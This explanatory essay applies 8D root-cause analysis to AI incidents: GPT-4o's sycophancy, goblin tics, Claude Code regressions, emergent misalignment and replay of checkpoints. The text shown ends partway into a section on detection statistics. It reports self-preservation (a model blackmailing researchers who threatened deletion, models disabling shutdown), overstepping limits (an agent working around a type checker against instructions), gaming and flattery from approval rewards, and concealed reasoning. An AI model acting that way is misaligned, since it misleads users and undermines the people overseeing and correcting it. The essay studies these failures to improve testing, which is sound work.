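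The complaints were the symptom that sets off D0. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco, which is the closest thing to D1. D2 requires a description in numbers, but the published record has none, either for the flattery or for the other behaviours OpenAI reported, which were validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

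OpenAI carried out containment, D3, in two stages. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Neither stage removed the fault completely. A system prompt is easy to edit but changes a model's answers less than further training does. OpenAI later acknowledged this in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on its next model's safety tests. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully dealing with sycophancy would require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models.

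OpenAI rolled back to a version that was also too flattering. Employees called the April update HH and its late-March predecessor GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to GG anyway because an even older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

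### Several changes that looked good alone

OpenAI usually builds an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately, then combining them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

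A small example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that training combines two signals, with a weight w on user approval:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary + w × approval

The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the approval signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. When w, the weight on the approval signal, is 0.2, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. One team makes a change that raises w to 0.3, and the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. Another team separately tests a different change with the same effect and gets the same result. Together, the two changes raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, so training starts to make flattery more likely.

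OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and the changes may have interacted in other ways. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings and that this reward proved too easy to exploit. In his view, reinforcement learning increases whichever of several rewards is easiest to increase. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own prompts, so any flattery in those answers is directed at them.

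OpenAI describes this cause cautiously, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". The rollback does little to show which change was responsible, because it removed them all at once. To separate their effects, engineers would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and OpenAI reported no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a narrower diagnosis from the war room, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

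GG is a problem for either diagnosis. If the March version already flattered people, a reward signal introduced in April cannot be the whole cause. That signal may not have been entirely new, though. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement on the incident, described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The search for the escape point can still start from OpenAI's suspected cause, as long as its conclusion is no firmer than the diagnosis.

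### Following the model downstream

If the combined reward caused the flattery, the first place to look is the training itself. A team could keep a few hundred pairs of answers, one frank and one flattering, and score them with the new mixture of reward signals before training on it. In the invented example, this check would have shown the flattering answer overtaking the frank one before any model had learned from the new mixture. OpenAI described no such check. It did know that each reward signal "has its quirks", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Still, the right pairs are much easier to specify once the failure has happened.

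The next control was offline evaluation of the finished model. OpenAI tested mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but most of them dealt with malicious users. Some tests covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also evaluated hallucination and deception, but it used those evaluations more to track progress than to stop a release. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

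There is a strong case that one of OpenAI's controls should have caught the flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI therefore had a written requirement but no inspection for it, whereas Eaton's inspectors had worked to an agreement that didn't mention grinding burn. Georgetown Law also points to two public sets of test questions on sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the launch process.

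A borrowed test might have missed the flattery, because much of the research that Georgetown Law summarises concerns models that agree with a user's false statements or political opinions. A model could correct a user's arithmetic, avoid echoing their politics, and still praise a hopeless business plan. OpenAI could settle the question by running the public tests on its saved copies of HH and GG and checking whether the scores differ from those of older versions. The post-mortem contains no such result.

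Next, people tried out the model by hand, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". According to the post-mortem, some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the article, this was before the launch.

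Both versions could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but never recorded it as a formal finding. In an 8D, though, they lead to different fixes. Testers who felt only a vague unease need a better procedure, perhaps a list of behaviours to look for. If they named the problem, the hands-on test worked and the failure lay with whoever received the warning.

### Why the user trial was poorly placed

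OpenAI also tried the update on a small share of users in an A/B test, comparing thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A candidate version called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

The training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. If that training worked at all, ratings in the trial would rise whether the model had learned to give better answers or more flattering ones. OpenAI couldn't tell from higher ratings which had happened, and a larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. In the invented example, a trial scored on approval would rank the flattering answer above the frank one, 0.9 to 0.4, which is the same wrong ranking that the approval signal produced in training.

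Preferences and return visits are separate measurements, but flattery can raise them too, so the same fault could go undetected in both the trial and the training. Catching it required a measurement that flattery doesn't improve, such as a judgement by someone other than the person talking to the model. Written comments might also have helped. Once everyone had the update, vocal users took only a weekend to identify a problem that the trial's aggregate figures had hidden.

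Even the order of the last checks is uncertain. OpenAI lists the user trial last, after the hands-on tests and the safety checks, but in the Times account the tone team examined HH after it had won the trial. Anyone who defines the escape point as the "earliest" control that should have caught the defect would have to settle their order before choosing between the user trial and the tone team's check.

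### The decision to launch

When OpenAI was deciding whether to launch the update, it had good test scores and happy trial users, but its testers had doubts. It launched because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest miss was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

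Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that a launch like this involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of them positive in this case. He writes that models often feel strange and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. This is a serious defence, because a tester's unease is useful evidence only if testers feel it more often about models that turn out to have problems than about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI didn't publish how often earlier doubts had proved right, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the warning deserved at the time.

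Unlike Eaton's form, OpenAI's post-mortem has no section on management causes, but outside accounts suggest some possible ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Lambert, who has talked to people doing this kind of training at several laboratories, says that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". The two claims are about different people, and those who train a model's behaviour may not care about a figure that matters a good deal to those who decide on its release. Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers and had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Those cuts may have mattered, but more time on the existing tests would not have revealed the flattery, because none of them measured it.

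The finding therefore depends on what "should have caught it" means:

| Reading of "should have caught it" | Escape point | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A check was possible there | The combined reward signal, in training | It is the place closest to the suspected cause |
| A written requirement called for a check there | Offline evaluation | The Model Spec forbade sycophancy, and no launch test measured it |
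| Somebody had the warning and could act on it | The launch decision | Testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched anyway |
| The rules in force obliged somebody to stop the model | None | Behaviour of this kind did not block launches in April 2025 |

The evidence best supports offline evaluation as the escape point. A check on the reward signal would have been closer to the cause, but it is hard to show that a competent team in early 2025 would have had one. A sycophancy test is easier to expect, because there was already a written rule, published material to build on and a competitor that had tested for sycophancy. The launch decision also needed repair, but a company that repaired only that would be relying on its testers' impressions to catch the next fault. The user trial isn't the escape point on any of these readings, because it could not separate better answers from more flattering ones.

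### Repairs to the cause and repairs to the controls

OpenAI promised changes in both of its statements. Sorted by what they would repair, the main ones are these:

| Promised change | What it repairs |
|---|---|
| Give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback | The cause |
| Refine training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy | The cause, with the system prompt as containment |
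| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process and broaden the offline evaluations | The missing or narrow tests |
| Improve A/B tests and sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers give direct feedback | The user trial |
| Give hands-on testing more weight, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good | The release gate |
| Announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Detection after release, because users know what to look for |
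| Let users choose among several personalities | Neither |

Both fixes for the cause come from the first statement. All six improvement headings in the post-mortem concern testing, approval or communication. Eaton's form had the same imbalance. OpenAI may have changed its reward signals without describing how, but Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

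### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI disclosed a fix for the cause in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It scored the model's responses to conversations representative of real use for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It also tested the model offline on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out a bad response. On this test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI did not explain the scale. In early A/B tests, random samples of the fast version's answers contained 69 percent less sycophancy than GPT-4o's for free users and 75 percent less for paying users.

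That is a large improvement, and it is reassuring that the offline scores and the samples from real use moved together. However, OpenAI compared the new model with the latest GPT-4o and did not report a score for HH, so its figures don't show whether the new test would have caught the April update. The test may also repeat the user trial's weakness. If the same grader scored the answers in training and in the test, a good result might mean only that the model had learned what that grader overlooks. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, similarly worries that training against visible sycophancy will teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice, though he still considers the move away from the blatant kind a large improvement in the short term.

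*OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, but did not withdraw it until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

OpenAI's later system cards covered related problems. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May 2026, describes tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations that change in response to the model's answers. The safety section of that card doesn't include a sycophancy evaluation, and neither does the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's next default models. OpenAI may still run one internally. A test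 for emotional reliance is not a substitute, because a model can flatter somebody's business plan without that person becoming attached to the model.

OpenAI's publications don't make clear whether a bad sycophancy score would now stop a launch. The company faced a comparable conflict between test results in its August 2026 release. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages violated policy, up from 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but launched the model anyway, explaining that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

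This looks like a repeat of April 2025, with OpenAI giving results from real users more weight than a pre-launch warning. The online evidence suited the question better this time, because OpenAI was looking for undesirable responses rather than signs that people liked the model. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their violation rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B results looked good, and it went ahead with this launch despite a significant decline on a self-harm test.

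Later accounts describe no failure as conspicuous as HH, but milder forms of the behaviour have persisted. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as cliffhangers that tempt the user to continue, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business*. Such phrasing is close to what the tone team had disliked in HH. Some users complained that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but TechRadar's reporter tried five ways of provoking flattery and reached a different conclusion in *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. Stanford researchers found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but that three had grown worse, including agreeing with the user, as Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

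A low overall rate of sycophancy can also include much higher rates on some subjects. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to figures Willison quoted in May 2026. A launch test that reports only an average could pass a model that flatters people mainly on the subjects where they are most easily misled.

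## Can an escape point be found when the cause is spread out or unknown?

The escape point is defined by its distance from the root cause, so a team that hasn't found the cause can't tell which control is closest to it. Ford's engineers could cut a valve open and find the burn, but the cause of an AI model's behaviour may be spread over several training decisions or lie in data with no obvious connection to the behaviour.

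Two incidents from early 2026 show why an escape point can be hard to find. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which came from one reward and spread well beyond the setting where that reward applied. Users of Anthropic's coding tool complained that its quality had generally declined, and the decline turned out to have three separate causes. Neither fault was dangerous, but the companies documented both unusually well.

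### How goblins got into GPT-5.5

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked that the check include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

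The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Most of them came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with a system prompt that asks for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was mentioned about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

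The prompt explained some of this, but mentions were also rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

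The habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was used. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the others.

Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples, which could then reinforce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

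OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI contained the problem with an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction's opening words: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

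This diagnosis is firmer than the one OpenAI gave for sycophancy, but it isn't complete. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the playfulness may have raised the reward, rather than the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would help show which one did. OpenAI didn't describe such a test or report results from a model trained entirely after the repairs.

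The case also breaks the assumption, which held for the valves, that the steps of the process run in a fixed order. The pipeline is a loop, because one model's answers become training material for the next. A review of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data comes after the reward that started the habit and before the behaviour that employees noticed in Codex. Whether that review is the "nearest" control depends on which model the team is investigating.

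The team can deal with the loop by treating each model as a separate product and answers from older models as incoming material, like steel from a supplier. For the model in which the habit began, the nearest place for a control is the Nerdy reward. For the goblins that GPT-5.5 picked up from its fine-tuning examples, it is the review of those examples. OpenAI named no escape point, so this reading is a reconstruction. The November count is a weaker candidate because it did detect the rise, and it was reasonable not to act when a rare, harmless word became somewhat more common.

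### Three product changes that looked like one decline

Claude Code is a tool that lets Anthropic's model Claude read, edit and run code in a user's project. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. Programs that used Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

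| Change | In force | What went wrong | What let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to avoid long pauses | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent | A decision that the time saved was worth a slight loss of quality |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
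| System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | Evaluations that were too narrow |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug especially hard to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

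Users also looked for the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. These symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later findings, but Laurenzo linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from view. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. If so, Laurenzo measured a real decline but attributed it to the wrong change, which is easy to do when the evidence is that two things happened at about the same time.

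The team separated the causes using the kind of description that D2 requires, which includes where and when the problem does not occur. The API was unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in the product. The newest model, Opus 4.7, was affected only by the change to the system prompt. The team split the complaint into three parts, each with its own cause and escape point.

The escape points also need different repairs. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium reasoning effort, and the company accepted the loss, so InfoQ is not quite right that Anthropic's evaluations and internal use failed to catch any of the three problems. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff", so the decision needed repair more than the tests did. Anthropic did need better tests for the system prompt. During the investigation it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and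 ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Other coding tools have similar gaps. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. One release increased the agent's token use by 139 percent and another by 182 percent, and both passed every automated check. The project tested whether its functions worked, but had no automated test of how well or efficiently the agent did its job.

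Anthropic could settle much of this because engineers can easily reverse a single product change. They can delete one line of a prompt and rerun the tests the same day, but undoing one influence on a model's training usually means retraining the model.

### Looking for the cause in rewards and data

The most convincing way to confirm a suspected cause is still Siemens's test, which here means removing the cause and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Researchers have done this with rewards as well as prompts. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* found that a model grader's preference can pass to another model through scores alone. When the experimenters removed only the part of the reward on which two graders differed, the preference no longer passed, but the rest of the reward still taught the model the required format. The removed part accounted for a few percent of the variation in the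 reward. An audit like OpenAI's could easily miss something that small, particularly if nobody knew which word or trait to look for.

For training data, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples. Doing this for every example is out of the question, so researchers use data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. The classic method, influence functions, uses this formula:

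influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour and L(z) is the model's error on training example z. The gradient ∇L(z) is how the error on z changes as the weights change, and ∇φ is the same for the behaviour. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the weights would shift if z counted slightly more. If the influence is large, whether positive or negative, that shift would change the behaviour a lot. H is far too big to compute exactly for a language model, so all practical versions approximate it.

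The results can be misleading even when the calculation is sound. An investigator usually starts from one bad answer, and the method may pick out training examples that merely share the answer's incidental vocabulary. Kowal and colleagues traced an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions linked it to examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the team instead traced a persona vector for "evil", the top examples covered subjects such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

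Different methods also rank the examples differently. In the same study, scores from the two gradient-based methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on most datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company investigating its own model might do the same unintentionally, for example by stopping at the first method that traces the behaviour to an outside supplier's data.

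Retraining is a good safeguard against both problems. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is an example that uses OLMo 2, a family of models released with copies from several stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused these requests on their own, but often complied if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

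The researchers took prompts on which the two copies behaved differently and computed the average difference in activations between the new answer and the old one. They then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude or explicit material in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on the top pairs reduced it by 78 percent but slightly lowered mathematics performance.

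The training pairs came from 20 language models, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84 percent. This result is the most useful one for finding an escape point because it suggests checking the models that supplied the data as well as the individual examples. Some of the behaviour remained after every repair, which shows how spread out the cause was.

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a model grader. The other two methods did better, however, when the researchers removed only a few examples. These prices are for a small model and a single stage of training. Both scoring and retraining would cost more for a leading commercial model.

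### Model forensics

Investigators may also need to find out why a finished model did something in a particular incident. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls this model forensics. It distinguishes misalignment, in which the model knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, in which the model did harm without realising.

The agent's intent affects which control should have caught the action. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and investigators should ask about stronger controls.

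The main obstacle is that several motives can fit the same action. The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one experiment, when people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, it blackmailed them 86 percent of the time. The rate fell to 18 percent when the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In another, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems because they were confused about which of two instructions took priority. They stopped doing so once the prompt made that clear.

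In a longer example, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, to add an automatic type checker to a software library and commit the change. The library was already full of type errors, which blocked the commit. The model violated its instructions 13 percent of the time by using a workaround instead of fixing all the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work it would take to fix them.

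To test whether the model was avoiding effort, the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workarounds became less frequent. They also asked the model what someone else should do in the same position. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task. Then they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrow review more often after a workaround, as a model that knew it was cheating might. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong, since the model may have recognised the test or not understood it.

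*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, accepts that nobody has access to the truth about a model's motives and relies on several independent experiments that support the same conclusion. This is weaker evidence than an engineer gets from cutting open a valve. An earlier post, *Why did my model do that*, reports that investigators can sometimes find a simple decisive factor but that complex settings are much harder. In one case, DeepSeek R1 was deceptive because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the experimenters had written for it.

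Forensics of this kind explains what triggered the behaviour, but not how the model acquired it. The sentence in the blackmail prompt accounts for most of the blackmail in that experiment, but not for whatever in training made the model respond to it that way. An investigator can therefore finish a careful forensic study and still not know where to start looking for the escape point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has separately proposed how to run investigations.

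### Emergent misalignment

The cause can be hard to find even when it is a single dataset. In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to general questions, and some models' answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises that work and notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational material had this effect.

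An investigator who saw only the answers would probably search the training data for violence and find none. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

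Standard safety tests can miss the change too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested misaligned models on a common benchmark of harmful requests and got no strong signal. They explain that emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves answers to harmful ones much the same. A developer whose tests all deal with malicious users would have the same blind spot that OpenAI had with sycophancy.

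How often this happens outside the laboratory is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o. They also tested 12 open models, but only two showed the effect consistently when the training was repeated with a different random seed. Both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment when they let a model cheat on real coding tasks, although its deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

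Researchers also disagree about how easily it can be reversed. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues saw a 14-billion-parameter model recover after only 40 examples, and it then stayed well behaved when they tried to misalign it again. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and much of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. A team that tests a suspected cause by adding or removing data should therefore check that it hasn't also changed something else, such as the length of the answers.

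Even with these doubts, the experiments are a problem for anyone who traces a failure to its cause by looking for a resemblance. Advice on brake pads has no obvious resemblance to a bank robbery. The link is inside the model, where Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after training on bad advice. It sometimes predicted misalignment before their tests of the model's answers detected any.

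### Finding the missed control by replay

A team can often make progress by starting from the behaviour instead of the cause. If it has kept old versions of the model, it can find out when the behaviour first appeared and then ask which controls it got past. This is replay, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training, along with the data, reward signals and system prompts in use at each stage.
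2. Build a test for the behaviour from the incident. Check that it fires on the released model and doesn't fire on an older version without the fault.
3. Run the test on the saved checkpoints in order, with the same prompts, settings and grader, and find the first one where it fires.
4. List the controls from the start of that training stage up to release, including any checks on the data and rewards that went into it.
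5. Run those controls again as they were at the time. The escape point is the earliest one that should have flagged the problem, or the earliest place where a suitable control was missing.

In OLMo 2, the checkpoint before DPO refuses harmful requests that include formatting instructions, but the checkpoint after DPO complies with many of them. A team could stop tracing the cause there and list the controls, starting with the review of the preference pairs and then the safety tests on the finished checkpoint. Both checkpoints would pass a safety test made up of plain harmful requests, so that test would be too narrow. The team could find this out without knowing which of the 378,000 preference pairs caused the change.

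The fourth step goes back to the start of the stage because a behaviour can appear some time after its cause. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every five training steps and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 out of 40 but showed no significant misalignment. If the team listed only the controls after the first bad checkpoint, it would leave out the review of the data that caused the problem. Even with this step, the team could miss a cause from a much earlier stage.

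The same experiments show why the checkpoints have to come from the actual training run. Qwen3-235B became misaligned after step 24 with one random seed and after step 12 with another. A team that lost its checkpoints and retrained the model might see misalignment begin at a different step, or not at all.

The result also depends on how the team defines the behaviour. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested four checkpoints of the newer OLMo 3 on questions that contained a hint about the answer. Following the hint first became common after fine-tuning on example answers, when the model was still fairly open about using it. Concealment rose at the next stage, DPO, even though the model followed hints less often. A team that defined the behaviour as following hints would therefore trace it to a different stage, and find a different escape point, than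 a team that defined it as hiding their use.

Sometimes the earliest checkpoint tested already has the fault. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well OLMo 3 distinguished sound sources from unsound ones at four stages after pretraining. Its score for spotting incoherent methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but its score for spotting fabricated statistics started at 0.02 and reached only 0.06. Because the first stage tested already had this weakness, the researchers could rule out the later stages as its origin but could not say where it began.

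Gradual changes cause a different difficulty, because which checkpoint counts as the first to show a behaviour may depend on the threshold the team has set. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reasoning about how the model is being graded becomes more common between early and late reinforcement-learning checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 line of models.

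Rare behaviour may not show up in a replay unless the team can make it more common. Goodfire did this with a method it calls model diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. When 5 percent of the training data was bad medical advice, the model gave a harmful answer to a test question about 1 time in 10,000, which rose to 1 in 30 with amplification. A team can therefore find a hidden change by sampling far fewer answers, but people don't use the amplified model, so its rate is a poor guide to how often users would be harmed.

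Testing for the goblins would be easy, since a program can count the word in answers from every saved checkpoint. This count is an incident-derived evaluation that nobody would have thought of in advance. A more general control would compare the frequency of every word between one version and the next and send the largest changes to a person. Running that control on old versions of the model would show whether it flags "goblin" or whether the word would be lost among hundreds of harmless changes. OpenAI could run these tests without knowing how much of the habit came from the Nerdy reward and how much from recycled answers.

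After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic replayed a single control, its automated code reviewer. The faulty change, which cleared old reasoning, had passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic reran the reviewer on that change with two versions of Claude, giving them the additional code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for more code repositories to the reviewer so that it would have the same context in normal use.

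The result supports the repair, but it doesn't prove that the original review should have caught the bug. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after shipping the faulty change, and the older model missed the bug even with the extra code. Anthropic didn't report how Opus 4.7 did without that code. It also didn't report how many false alarms the model raised on sound changes, which matters because a reviewer that objects to everything would pass the same back-test.

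A test that left a session idle for more than an hour and then continued it for several turns is a better candidate for the missing control. Someone would have had to think of checking that the reasoning was cleared once and then kept, but the test would not have required a newer model. Anthropic would still have had to run it in a version of the tool where the display experiment did not suppress the bug.

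## When can we say that a statistical test should have caught it?

A replay can show that a control would catch a failure today, but not whether the control should have caught it at the time, because an evaluation only samples the model's behaviour. If a hardness gauge gives a wrong reading, the gauge or its user is at fault. But an evaluation can have suitable prompts and an accurate grader and still miss a behaviour because the model happened not to show it during the test. Before investigators call an evaluation the escape point, they need to know how likely it was to catch the behaviour.

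### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's answers, and that the grader flags it with probability s when it is there (the grader's sensitivity). The chance that any one answer contains the behaviour and gets flagged is p times s, so the chance of no detection is 1 − ps. For n independent answers, the chance of no detection in any of them is 1 − ps multiplied by itself n times. That gives:

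chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

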